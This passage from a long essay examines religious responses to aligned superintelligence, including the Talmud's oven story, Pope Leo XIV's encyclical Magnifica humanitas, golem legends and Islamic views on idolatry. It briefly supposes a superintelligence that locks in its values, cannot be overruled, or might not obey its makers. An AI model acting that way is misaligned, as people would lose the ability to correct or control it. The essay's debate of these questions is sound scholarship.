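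Most advice from a superintelligence would mix questions of fact with questions of judgment. It might report that a laboratory in North Korea is growing a plague and advise bombing it, which would kill the staff and risk a war. The story gives people a reason to decide for themselves whether to bomb the laboratory, but no reason to distrust the machine about the plague. Mistakes would also do far more harm than they did in the study hall, where the sages burned some ritually pure items.

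The sages' authority came from God, and secular people cannot claim such authority. But a machine has a weaker claim to obedience than the heavenly voice, which spoke for the author of the law. Gregory Kaebnick observes in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* (2026) that nothing becomes good just because an AI chose it. People would have reason to defer to a machine only because it was usually right, and in Nissim's reading the sages did not have to defer even when they were certain who was right.

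Joshua appeals to the actual majority in the room, while Yudkowsky appeals to an extrapolated one. The voice could have said that most of the sages would agree with Eliezer if they knew what God knows. But by Nissim's account, they already accepted that Eliezer was right and still voted against him. The story therefore favours the actual majority, which anyone in the room can count, over an extrapolated one that only the machine can count.

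But the sages were a small group of trained men who ruled for everybody else, so their vote was less democratic than it looks. The verse they relied on, Exodus 23:2, also begins with a warning not to follow a majority into wrongdoing.

Later judges could at least revisit such decisions, whereas nobody could reopen a secret decision to bomb a laboratory. The Mishnah, the older legal code on which the Talmud comments, records rejected opinions so that a later court can rely on them if it is greater than the earlier one in both wisdom and number, according to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5*.

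The Talmud sometimes accepts heavenly voices. In another passage, a heavenly voice settles a long dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai in favour of Hillel. According to the passage, as quoted in Sefaria's *The Oral Talmud with Benay Lappe and Dan Libenson Episode 44*, this was because Hillel's followers were agreeable and taught their opponents' opinions before their own.

Samuel's retelling ends with God's smile. *Argumentation and Its Limits* objects to versions that stop there, because the story continues. The sages burn everything Eliezer had ruled pure, and they ostracise him. He weeps, and a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley are ruined. Gamaliel, the head of the sages, almost drowns at sea and later dies after Eliezer prays. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who concludes that God accepts majority rule but not as an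 excuse for causing pain. Joshua's principle leaves decisions to humans, but it would not protect the 1.6 billion from a human majority that treated them as the sages treated Eliezer.

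## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and the limits of alignment

The story of the oven leaves decisions to human beings, but it doesn't settle which people should make them. Pope Leo XIV took up that question in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal papal letter, on protecting the human person in an age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers and their employers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican published the new letter ten days later.

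Many of the encyclical's 245 paragraphs are about Catholic social teaching in general. In those on AI, Leo argues that it is not enough for a machine to have good values if a few people chose them for everybody, and that people would lose something if technology freed them from all their limits. Leo never mentions superintelligence, but both arguments would apply to an AI that worked exactly as its makers intended.

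### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo opens with two building projects from the Bible and returns to them later (90, 129). In Genesis, people who share one language start building the Tower of Babel to reach the heavens. They want to make a name for themselves and fear being scattered over the earth, but God confuses their language and they scatter. In the book of Nehemiah, Nehemiah, an official at the Persian court, travels to Jerusalem and organises the residents to repair its ruined walls, many on the stretch nearest their own house. He also makes rich lenders return the fields they have taken from the poor. America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, describes Leo's Babel as a warning against technological arrogance and his Nehemiah as a model of solidarity.

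*Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem*, a commentary from ICLRS, a centre for law and religion, puts Leo's question as "whose city is being built, and for whom?" Both groups build something, so the contrast isn't between using technology and giving it up. Ng had used the Tower of Babel to accuse AI's builders of wanting independence from God. Leo shares that concern, but he also dislikes Babel's uniformity and prefers a city that different people build together. An aligned superintelligence that governed everyone by one set of values would share that uniformity even if the values were good.

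The story of Babel in Genesis also fits the charge that aligned superintelligence would be hubris even if it succeeded. God says that nothing the builders propose will now be impossible for them, rather than predicting that the tower will fall.

In one Jewish reading of the Babel story, the wrong lies in how the builders treat people during construction. A Tech Policy Press article on rabbinic views of Babel retells a legend from *Pirkei d'Rabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval work, in which the tower grows so tall that a brick takes a year to reach the top. The builders keep working when a worker falls to his death, but sit down and weep when a brick falls. Finishing the tower would not have excused this, just as making a helpful machine would not excuse a company that had treated people this way to build it.

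Nehemiah's project was more collaborative than Babel, but he is an uncomfortable model because he still decided who could join it. He had the king's commission and an armed escort, and he told the leaders of neighbouring peoples that they had no share in Jerusalem. Anyone who proposes that "the public" should choose an AI's values also has to decide who belongs to the public.

### Who decides the morality

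Leo borrows the phrase "technocratic paradigm" from *Laudato si'*, his predecessor Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. He means the habit of letting "the logic of efficiency, control and profit" alone shape decisions, until technology becomes "the standard by which everything is judged" (92). He considers this habit a deeper problem than any particular AI system (92–94). If a care home's software counts the residents each nurse visits in an hour, a nurse who sits with a frightened man until he falls asleep will look inefficient, even though the software is working perfectly.

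An alignment researcher could answer that the software had the wrong goal and should have given weight to the man's comfort. That would be a real improvement for him. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give comfort, and Leo argues in paragraph 107 that aligning an AI with moral values is not enough when only a few people decide what the morality is.

Even if a machine follows its values faithfully, a private group chose those values without public debate. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, calls this objection the "insufficiency critique" because better engineering cannot answer it.

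Suppose a company's model perfectly follows its written values, which require it to present assisted dying as one reasonable choice among several. A Catholic hospital in Manila and a clinic in Amsterdam both rely on it. The doctors in Amsterdam may be content and those in Manila appalled, but neither group had a say. If the company reversed the instruction, the complaints would come from Amsterdam instead, and the company would still be deciding for both.

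Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) avoids the simplest form of this objection because it draws its values from everyone alive. But people would take part only by being modeled by the machine. They would not hear one another's arguments or have to answer them, whereas Leo wants a process that lets communities participate and ask questions, even if this means "slowing things down" (107).

Delay also harms people. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if an AI could design a much better vaccine, a year of consultation might lead to a great many deaths. People can stop using a vaccine, so it doesn't need humanity's agreement. Consultation is easier to justify when a decision would be hard to reverse, as the choice of a sovereign AI's values would be.

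Leo's objection in paragraph 107 also leaves a way to build a superintelligence. If a worldwide assembly spent ten years debating the machine's values, and nearly every nation accepted the result, his complaint that a few private decision-makers had chosen those values would no longer apply. Lewis would still object on behalf of later generations, and Sparrow would still object because no one could overrule the machine afterwards.

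Leo can't think that public debate makes values correct, because the Catholic Church teaches that some acts are wrong whatever the majority believes. A Catholic who defends debate must therefore value it for some other reason. One possible reason is that people have a right to share in decisions about their own lives even when somebody else knows the answer, which was roughly Rabbi Joshua's position. Catholic teaching also includes subsidiarity, the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do well. The Jesuit writer Spadaro notes in *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* that the Vatican had already applied this principle to AI in 2025, when it called for regulation at several levels of society.

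Some people in the industry agree with Leo about the problem. Umbrello lists five papers from 2025 and 2026 in which he thinks researchers at Apple, Microsoft AI and Anthropic reached the insufficiency critique independently. Wagman (2026), in an opinion piece republished by Harvard's Kennedy School, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Amodei added that leaders like him should not be the ones to decide the technology's future. This is good evidence that people can accept Leo's diagnosis without being Catholic, though it doesn't show that the labs have handed the decision to anyone else.

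### Disarming AI

Leo also calls for people to "disarm" AI (110). He wants a particular person to answer for every lethal decision in war, but he also uses "disarm" in a much wider sense, to mean that people should stop developing and using AI to beat rivals. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), a mostly critical article, approves of his attack on the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which companies and governments run to gain dominance.

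A benevolent singleton would also end the race, but Leo could hardly welcome one, because he objects to concentrated power as well as competition. He complains that private companies already have resources and a capacity to act that "surpass those of many Governments". Like Jonas, he wants people to restrain themselves.

In the next paragraph (111), he calls innovation a possible share in God's work of creation, and elsewhere he describes AI as neither "inherently evil" nor necessarily hostile to humanity. On his account, making a powerful machine would be a trespass only because of what people wanted it to replace or the power they took over others by making it.

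Leo then warns against making intelligence absolute (113). If intelligence determined a being's worth, a professor would matter more than a patient with dementia, and a superintelligence would matter more than both. Leo rejects this ranking because he believes that people have equal dignity whatever their abilities. His argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the most intelligent mind should rule because of its intelligence. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who never assumed that intelligence alone makes a mind trustworthy.

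### Limits, love and grace

The encyclical's central theological argument is about human limits (118–122). Leo thinks modern culture treats weakness and dependence "as a defect to be corrected", whereas he sees them as the place where love matures. In *AI’s Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, published in The New Atlantis, the Catholic writer Leah Libresco Sargeant (2026) quotes him as writing that people who love "cannot avoid passing through trial and suffering", and that a life that gave this up to transcend every limit "would no longer be human".

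Leo argues that people who cannot manage alone need one another, and that this need gives them occasions for patience and care. He also argues that love exposes people to loss, since a couple who stay together know that one of them will probably die first. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrinal office, defended the first argument at the launch, saying that "it is precisely in being limited that there is room for compassion" (Catholic Herald, 2026). He went further on the second, suggesting that people who escaped pain entirely might have to extinguish love as well.

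The cardinal's suggestion is hard to accept as a general truth about love, even for a Christian. Christians believe that God loves perfectly and needs nothing. They also hope for a heaven without death or mourning, where people presumably still love one another. So limits can't be necessary for all love. At most, they are necessary for how people learn to love in this life.

Leo answers this with his account of grace, the Christian term for help that God gives freely (126–128). He agrees that people can become "more than human", but he thinks they do so by receiving a share in God's life as a gift, which no technique can produce. On this view, heaven doesn't contradict the praise of limits, because the people there have not engineered their way out of being human. Rowlands (2026), a professor of Catholic social thought who spoke at the launch, described the alternative as "striving to become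 our own gods".

The difference between a gift and an achievement matters even to people who don't believe in grace. Someone who programmed a friend to forgive him would not have been forgiven. But this comparison shows only that an aligned superintelligence could not give people certain things. A machine that cured their illnesses without pretending to save their souls would not be offering those things, and Leo's objection applies only when people expect a machine to provide them.

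### Whether praising limits excuses suffering

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, had quarrelled with Leo before the encyclical appeared. At an earlier audience, he had asked whether science could really defeat death and whether it could guarantee that a life without death would be happy. He called death a part of life and a passage to eternal life, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV criticizes transhumanism*. Lincoln Cannon, who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association, objected in a January 2026 essay, *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death* (Cannon, 2026).

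The objection is that if an aligned superintelligence could end cancer, a leader who praised frailty might encourage people to accept deaths they could have prevented. As with Hick's defence of hardship, the person who learns compassion is often not the one who suffers.

Leo's defenders say he never praised suffering. The Catholic magazine Omnes argues that the encyclical "does not idealize suffering or glorify precariousness", and that Leo claims only that frailty can lead people to solidarity and care. Catholic practice supports this reading. In 1957 Pius XII told doctors they could give dying patients painkillers even if the drugs might shorten their lives, and the Church runs thousands of hospitals. Fernández also qualified his claim, saying that a limit is "not always" a flaw to be corrected.

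That caution gives people no way to tell which limits to keep. Life expectancy has more than doubled worldwide since 1900, and parents do not seem to love their children less now that fewer children die. If a machine let people live to 200, they would still die, need one another and lose people they loved. Leo's argument therefore gives little reason to refuse any particular cure. It is mainly an argument against wanting to be free of all dependence, and few people who hope for a cure for cancer want that.

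Religious critics have also found Leo's picture of humanity too static. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Delio, 2026), the theologian and Franciscan sister Ilia Delio thinks his advice amounts to telling people to "remain" human, which she finds too small an answer for the Christian tradition. Teilhard was a Jesuit who believed that humanity was still evolving towards God. A Christian transhumanist response, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, is friendlier to Leo and adopts his question about what new technologies will do for "the least among us". A transhumanist who asks that question can still support a cure for ageing, provided that poor people get it too.

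### The missing superintelligence

Leo discusses neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Transformer calls the encyclical "woefully dated" and compares it to a 2022 paper on AI ethics because of its attention to algorithmic bias, water use and control of data. Transformer makes a similar complaint about Leo's recommendation of retraining, which suits workers who lose one kind of job but not a society in which machines do nearly everything. Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, would forgive many of the encyclical's flaws for the sake of an alliance against reckless companies. He considers its failure to discuss misaligned superintelligence a worse flaw than Leo's attachment to paid work.

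These are serious complaints about a letter on the future of AI, but they weaken its arguments about alignment less, because those arguments don't depend on a catastrophe. It is a problem if a few people choose the values of a chatbot for a billion users, and a larger one if the chatbot comes to rule them. Because of the silence, though, nobody can quote the encyclical as a ruling on aligned superintelligence. Leo criticises a vision of humanity and a concentration of power, and readers have to apply the criticism to particular designs themselves.

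The Vatican had been more direct sixteen months earlier. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025, mentions that some researchers expect superintelligence and others fear it. It also warns against idolatry. The psalms mock idols for having mouths but being unable to speak. The note observes that AI can at least seem to speak, so it may tempt people more than a statue did. It adds that people who put AI in God's place would be worshipping humanity, because humans made the machine and trained it on their own words.

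An aligned superintelligence would be an even stronger temptation to idolatry. The Bible usually mocks idols for doing nothing for the people who pray to them, but an aligned superintelligence might cure a worshipper's child. Only the Bible's other objection, that people are bowing to their own work, would apply, and it depends on believing that God alone deserves worship.

As Spadaro explains, an encyclical such as *Magnifica humanitas* carries more authority than a departmental note. Leo also writes of an "idolatry of profit", which shifts the charge of idolatry from users who might revere the machine to the companies that build it. This makes his criticism easier for secular readers to share. John Plotz, an English professor who expected to dislike the encyclical, came to admire it largely because he thought its main subject was power. In *How I Learned to Fear AI*, Plotz (2026) still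 has doubts about Leo's human-centred view of the world, which posthumanists criticise much more strongly.

In October the Jesuit priest Sam Sawyer returned to the subject in *America*. According to the summary of his *How to worry about A.I. without despairing* (2026), readers probably worry "for the wrong reasons—or at least not all of the reasons".

### An AI builder at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who leads research into what happens inside AI models, spoke at the launch. In his speech, published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every leading lab works under pressures that can conflict with doing right, including money, geopolitics and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing".

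Suleyman had denied that his team was climbing a mountain for its own sake, so Olah's admission is unusual. It is some evidence, from a person well placed to know, that hubris as a vice exists in the labs. It also does his company little harm, since a lab that admits to pride may look more trustworthy than one that doesn't.

Olah's request answers Leo only in part. A critic can tell a lab that it has chosen the wrong values, but the lab can still keep them. Olah said that the character of an AI is a question for religion, philosophy and "society at large", which is close to paragraph 107, but he did not say that society should be able to overrule Anthropic. He also took for granted that the technology might be coming whatever anyone decided, and asked how to make it go well.

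Leo and Olah disagree about what AI systems are. Leo accepts that developers "cultivate" them more than they build them (98), and Olah likewise said that developers grow them and don't fully understand the result. But Leo firmly distinguishes AI from human minds (99), while Olah reported that his team finds internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and said he didn't know what that meant. Umphrey (2026), in *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether the Vatican and Anthropic are as united as they looked. They differ on this point, and the difference matters for alignment because, if an AI system is only a tool, shaping its character wrongs nobody except perhaps the people who have to live with it.

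### A god small enough to be safe

Sargeant thinks the builders of Babel were afraid as well as proud. They wanted to reach the sky but did not want to find anyone there, so they settled for a god "small enough to be safer than the True God". In her view, idolatry is a failure of ambition. She gives the example of a woman who told her son how happy she was with an AI boyfriend who went everywhere with her, never left socks for her to pick up, and could be turned off.

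The AI boyfriend is aligned in the most ordinary sense, because it does what its user wants. Sargeant objects to the desire itself, because she thinks the woman has traded a real meeting with another person for one she controls completely. In her view, people who make the world small enough to control are trying to put themselves beyond God. The woman might reply that she had tried love with another person and found it worse. Sargeant can say that the woman is missing something, but that is harder to prove to someone who says she is content.

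Her criticism fits an obedient AI much better than a sovereign one. Nobody could switch off a superintelligence that ruled the world, and it might demand a lot from people. Critics could not then accuse its builders of wanting a god without demands, but could still accuse them of wanting to write the demands themselves.

Some AI leaders describe a future in which people live happily alongside "machines of loving grace", the phrase Amodei used as the title of a 2024 essay. In *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*, the secular writer Cal Newport calls this "hubris" and "a new Tower of Babel built out of GPUs", the chips that run AI. He thinks companies should make useful tools instead. Newport is objecting to a future in which alignment has succeeded and the machines are kind, but a preference for tools doesn't by itself explain what is wrong with kind machines.

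A founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, was not worried about idolatry. According to Gregory Kaebnick's essay for The Hastings Center, the founder told a New York Times reporter that AI would achieve "the outcomes that many religions claim their deities would be able to achieve". Kaebnick asks whether anyone could still make demands of such an AI, and turns to the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether good things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good.

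Many believers reject the puzzle because they think God and goodness are inseparable. Kaebnick points out that the same isn't true of AI, since it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something terrible. So people need a standard of goodness that doesn't come from the machine, and they should hold the machine to it however powerful it becomes. He fears the attitude that whatever AI does is "gonna be great", which he considers blind acceptance.

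A defender of alignment can agree with nearly all of this. An aligned AI is supposed to choose things because they are good, and its makers need an independent idea of goodness to aim for it. But once the machine judges better than they do, they face Rubin's difficulty about recognising a moral superior. The regulation and understanding that Kaebnick recommends would work while people can still follow what the machine is doing, but the makers of a sovereign AI would be asking everyone to keep accepting its decisions after they can no longer follow them.

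## Idolatry or co-creation: the dispute among theologians

Sargeant and the Vatican both warned that people might make an idol of AI. Theologians disagree about whether building a superintelligence is itself idolatry or whether only being devoted to it would be. Some think making new things, perhaps even new minds, is part of what God asks of human beings.

### What makes something an idol

An idol need not be a statue. Muehlenberg (2025), in *The Religion of Transhumanism*, quotes the theologian Brent Waters, who takes from Martin Luther the idea that whatever people place their confidence in is their god. By that test, people can make an idol of money, an army or a machine without ever kneeling to it. For an aligned superintelligence, the argument runs like this:

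1. People owe their deepest trust and obedience to God alone.
2. Whatever they trust and obey in that way is their god, whatever they call it.
3. Nothing that human hands have made deserves such trust, however well it works.
4. People trust a thing more when it keeps helping them.
5. So the better the machine behaves, the more likely people are to make an idol of it.

In the book of Numbers, Moses makes a bronze snake on God's orders, and people with snakebites recover when they look at it. Centuries later, in the second book of Kings, the Israelites are burning incense to the snake, and King Hezekiah smashes it. Moses did nothing wrong by making it, and people presumably revered it because it had once worked. Hezekiah could still destroy it, though, which nobody could do to a sovereign superintelligence.

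Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, asks in *Technological Salvation?* whether people should trust technology, God or both. For most purposes the answer is surely both, since a passenger can trust a pilot and still pray. Ordinary reliance of this kind isn't idolatry. The dispute is about a different kind of trust, such as asking a machine what to live for and accepting the answer because the machine gave it.

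An aligned machine might discourage this, but people might not listen. In the Acts of the Apostles, Paul heals a lame man at Lystra, and the crowd decides that he and his companion Barnabas are gods. The two men tear their clothes and insist that they are only human, but they can hardly stop the crowd from sacrificing to them.

### Techno-idolatry and its critics

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought who has edited a book on Jonas's legacy, accuses transhumanism of idolatry. In the Patheos interview *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (2023), she says that transhumanists not only use inventions to improve life but also consider technology itself "a force of salvation" and venerate the inventors. She says that Judaism, as she understands it, expects people to imitate God but not to be God.

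Sherbert (2025), in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*, replies that she confuses idols, which take God's place, with fetishes. He borrows his sense of "fetish" from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida: something that stands for what is absent and keeps people reaching towards it. Jews blow a ram's horn to call one another to repentance, and bind small boxes of scripture to their bodies when they pray, without supposing that God is inside either object. Sherbert argues that AI can be a sign of this kind for transhumanists, but becomes an idol when they take it for the fulfilment of their hopes. He sees this danger in the "AI messiah" of writers such as Ray Kurzweil, who confidently expects machines to bring about a new age by 2045.

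Sherbert's test hardly depends on how well the machine behaves. A superintelligence that locked in its values would fail even if the values were excellent, while one that people could question and replace might pass. But the test seems too strict. Sherbert follows Derrida in thinking that even a messiah who actually arrived would risk becoming an idol, because the promise has to stay open. Christians, however, believe that the Messiah has already come, and the parents of a sick child want an actual cure.

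Tirosh-Samuelson returned to the subject in 2026, in a debate that Peters published as *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*. She opposed the proposition that society should support AI that enhances humanity or even produces a posthuman species, and she called transhumanism a programme for "the planned obsolescence of humanity". She wanted careful regulation of AI research itself. Alignment would not remove her main objection, because people might willingly use an aligned machine to replace themselves.

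Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher who also writes theology, answered that she treats AI, enhancement and posthumanism as one thing, when a program that helps a doctor diagnose cancer does not replace anyone. He also asked whether AI might have a place in God's providence. But he agreed that transhumanism can become a "Pelagian self-salvation", after Pelagius, whose opponents accused him of teaching that people could save themselves by their own efforts.

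### The created co-creator

Philip Hefner, a Lutheran who taught in Chicago, gave theologians their main alternative to the idolatry argument. His central idea, as Turk (2024) describes it in *Remembering Philip Hefner (1932–2024)*, is that God created human beings to be co-creators. Because they are created, they belong to nature and depend on God, and as co-creators they are free to carry God's purposes further by making new things.

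In *Theology and Technology*, Herzfeld gives the example of a vaccine, for which human inventiveness supplies the means to God's purpose of healing. On this view, a scientist who, out of humility, refused to develop the vaccine would be neglecting a duty. Peters likewise argues in *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator* that whole communities of faith have a positive responsibility to use technology to transform the world.

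Hefner applied the idea to artificial minds in an interview with Peters, published by Patheos as *Creating an AI Co-Creator?* (2023). He says robots will never have to *be* human to do what humans do, just as a dog that fetches a beer from the fridge doesn't become a person. But he thinks that the better robots serve human needs, the more like people they become, until "the human-created co-creator will have created its own co-creator". He likewise says that people become more godlike as they serve God's purposes better. For Hefner, then, alignment would be part of what makes a machine a co-creator.

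Making the machine good would not be enough, because the chain from God to people to machines works only if the people want what God wants. Hefner borrowed the word "demonic" from the theologian Paul Tillich for "the good turned against itself", and his example is an AI process conceived without evil intent that ends up killing people, perhaps in drones. A machine that did exactly what a cruel government wanted would be aligned with its owners but also demonic in this sense.

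The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston denounced the idea of humans as co-creators at a conference in Amsterdam, calling it a threat to nature. Herzfeld reports another complaint, that "co-creator" comes dangerously close to a claim of equality with God. She cites Victoria Lorrimar, who has also described how much later theology of technology owes to Hefner. Peters answers that only God creates from nothing, while people rearrange what already exists.

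This answer protects God's uniqueness as a maker, but it doesn't limit what people may make, since they would build even the most powerful superintelligence from existing materials such as sand and metal. It also leaves out that the God of the Bible rules as well as creates. Someone could accept that God wants people to make new minds but deny that he wants them to make a new ruler. Hefner's idea is therefore a good reply to people who object to building a superintelligence, but a much weaker reply to those who object to being ruled by one.

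### The golem as permitted making

Judaism has its own stories about artificial people, later called golems. In the Talmud's tractate Sanhedrin, the sage Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. Two other sages make a calf every Sabbath eve and eat it. When the rabbis later separate forbidden magic from permitted acts, they class making the calf as permitted from the start. On this reading, making a creature isn't a sin in itself, and Rava made his man through learning and piety rather than rebellion.

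A medieval legend is more cautious. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man, a golem, with the words "the Lord God is truth" on his forehead. The golem scrapes off one letter, changing *emet* ("truth") to *met* ("dead"), so that the words read "the Lord God is dead". When Jeremiah asks why, the golem tells him about an architect who taught two pupils everything he knew. The pupils set up on their own, charged less, and soon received all the honour that had gone to their teacher. The golem says that now that Jeremiah and his son have made a man, people will decide that there is no God except the two of them. They unmake him on his advice.

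This golem is about as well aligned as a creature could be, since he tells his makers the truth and helps them destroy him. But people will give his makers honour that belongs to God, and they will give more of it the more impressive he is. Tirosh-Samuelson says much the same about technology company founders.

Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist, also blames people. Peters quotes him as writing that AI, "like a golem or genie, will do what we ask it to do", and that people will ask for sinful things. The Forward's *How do we prevent the worst-case AI scenario?* seeks to reform AI developers rather than forbid their work. It uses Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik's reading of Genesis, in which the first Adam masters the world through science and the second asks what the world is for, and urges developers to be both. A religious developer might be humbler, but faith doesn't make anyone's engineering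 safer, and it wouldn't stop other people from revering what the developer builds.

### Hidden idolatry in Islam

Most Muslim jurists regard AI as permissible in itself and judge it by its use, according to Engels's *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*. The gravest sin in Islam is *shirk*, associating partners with God. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, argues that merely using an intelligent machine isn't shirk, even if the machine acts autonomously. But people who trust its answers as absolute moral guidance, or as a verdict on their fate, may approach what the medieval theologian al-Ghazali called "hidden shirk".

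Abdelnour mentions matchmaking as one risk. A woman who asks an AI to find men who share her interests is using a tool. If she marries one of them because the AI told her he was her destiny, she has given it a role that belongs to God. Better alignment would improve the match but also make this mistake easier. Coherent extrapolated volition would be especially risky on this account if people treated its conclusions as the final authority on right and wrong.

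Abdelnour does not want Muslims to reject the technology. The Qur'an makes human beings God's stewards on earth, and he thinks stewards must pursue benefits as well as prevent harm, a view close to Hefner's. He also notes that the Qur'an places understanding in the heart, and argues that AI has no heart in this sense, however well it reasons.

Yusuf Çelik accepts that a superintelligence would surpass people. In *Answering Divine Love*, he notes that older Sunni commentators held that knowledge and stewardship set human beings apart from the angels, and he expects both distinctions to disappear. As Abdelnour explains, Çelik thinks people would still be distinct in their ability to answer God's love through vulnerability and moral struggle. If he is right, Muslims can accept a machine cleverer than they are without losing their place before God.

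*Humility or Hubris* (2026), a November editorial in the Canadian Muslim Journal, has a more alarmed tone. In the Qur'an, God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and Iblis, the devil, refuses because "I am better than him." The editorial argues that people make the same mistake when they measure human worth by computing speed. It also compares the promise of escaping death to Satan's offer of a Tree of Immortality. By contrast, it describes angels as having great power and no pride, and says AI can follow their example when it serves people.

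An obedient, aligned superintelligence would seem to fit the description of an angel. The editorial still supports global limits on superintelligence, relying mostly on warnings from the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton that such a machine might not obey. Only its complaint about "turning a tool into a god" would apply to an obedient machine.

### Objecting to the machine or to its worship

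Protestant critics in 2026 were similarly divided. In September, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reported several British Christians' views on superintelligence. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, said that since the Tower of Babel people have used technology to seek fame and fortune and "to find security outside God". Others thought forecasts of human extinction were exaggerated, and the biophysicist David Watts called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth. All agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer.

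In October, The Wall Street Journal reported on a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor, to his congregation of about 150 in South Carolina. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) quotes him as telling them, "AI wants to be God." Hutchinson says his congregation is more anxious about AI than it has been about anything else in his roughly fifty years of preaching. Taken literally, his warning describes a misaligned machine, because an aligned one would not want to be God. Wilkinson's criticism is harder to answer, because a safe machine offers people more security outside God than a dangerous one does.

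Other believers object to the machine whether or not anyone worships it. Hardev Singh Virk, a Sikh scholar in Punjab, holds that consciousness is God's gift to humans alone and that Sikh scripture "does not sanction such prototype machines which act as superhumans". Alignment would not answer Virk's objection, and it would answer the complaint about rank that Ng made in Christianity Today only if the machine stayed subordinate.

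A group of American evangelical leaders took a third position in an open letter to President Trump in May 2025. They asked for powerful AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". That objection would no longer apply if somebody learned to control such machines.

If a superintelligence that ends disease would attract worship almost everywhere, believers who object only to idolatry have a reason to oppose building it. A town council that knows most residents will pray to a new statue has the same kind of reason not to put it up, even if the sculptor means no harm. The objection seems to give no reason for a ban if believers could teach enough of their neighbours to use the superintelligence soberly.

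### Religions without a creator's place to take

Buddhists don't believe in a creator God, so for them a machine can't usurp his place. They usually trace suffering to craving and attachment to a self. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), Peters discusses the Slovenian scholar Primož Krašovec, who welcomes what he calls "machine Buddhism". In Krašovec's view, human intelligence serves the body's cravings, which distort it, while a machine without a self could think without them.

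On this view, alignment could be the mistake, because fitting a selfless intelligence to human desires would make it serve the cravings that Buddhists try to overcome. Coherent extrapolated volition might escape this criticism if people who knew more would want to crave less. But Krašovec doesn't speak for Buddhists in general, and many of them would ask whether a mind without cravings had any compassion.

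Many Hindus believe in a creator but don't generally share the Bible's horror of images. Priests ritually invite a god to dwell in a statue, and at the festival of Ayudha Puja people garland their tools, cars and even computers. A Hindu critic therefore can't fault reverence for a human-made object by itself, but could cite the Bhagavad Gita, which teaches that a person deluded by ego thinks "I am the doer". An engineer whose superintelligence worked perfectly might find that delusion harder to give up than one whose machine had failed.

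### If the machine were a neighbour

Most of these arguments assume that a superintelligence would be a thing rather than a self, but Peters isn't sure. He lists seven marks of intelligence, including inner life, intention, self-reflection and judgment, and thinks the essential one is a self that sets its own goals. He considers such a self unlikely in today's kind of AI but not impossible in a later one. If it appeared, people who kept it aligned by force might be "slavers denying dignity to those who deserve it". If governments prevent anyone from building it, we may never learn whether it was possible.

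Herzfeld, who teaches both computer science and theology, thinks treating AI as a person is a category error. In a 2026 contribution to Peters's *Debating AI. Noreen Herzfeld asks*, she discusses Anthropic's discovery of something like a mental workspace inside its chatbot Claude, where concepts are available for reasoning before they appear in an answer. She accepts that this resembles one part of human consciousness. But she says Claude can connect "green" with "tree" without remembering the tree that held its childhood swing, because it has no body and never had a childhood. She adds that Christians have a particular reason to care about bodies, since they believe God took on a human body.

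The Orthodox theologian Marius Dorobantu finds nothing in Christian teaching that rules out an artificial person. If one ever appeared, he writes, Christians should rejoice at the chance to love "their new neighbors", who might even come to know God. People who worshipped such a being would still be idolaters, just as the crowd at Lystra would have been if it had sacrificed to Paul. Its makers would also have to ask what they owed it, and whether they had any right to decide what it should want. In Herzfeld's view, they owe it nothing, and alignment is simply part of building a good tool.

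## Readings of benevolent superintelligence as apocalyptic or gnostic hope

Theologians who warn about idolatry mostly worry about how people would treat a superintelligence once they had one. Other scholars look for religion in the hope that leads people to build it, and compare that hope with two old patterns of belief, the apocalyptic and the gnostic. Critics use the comparison to suggest that the builders are seeking salvation while believing they are doing engineering.

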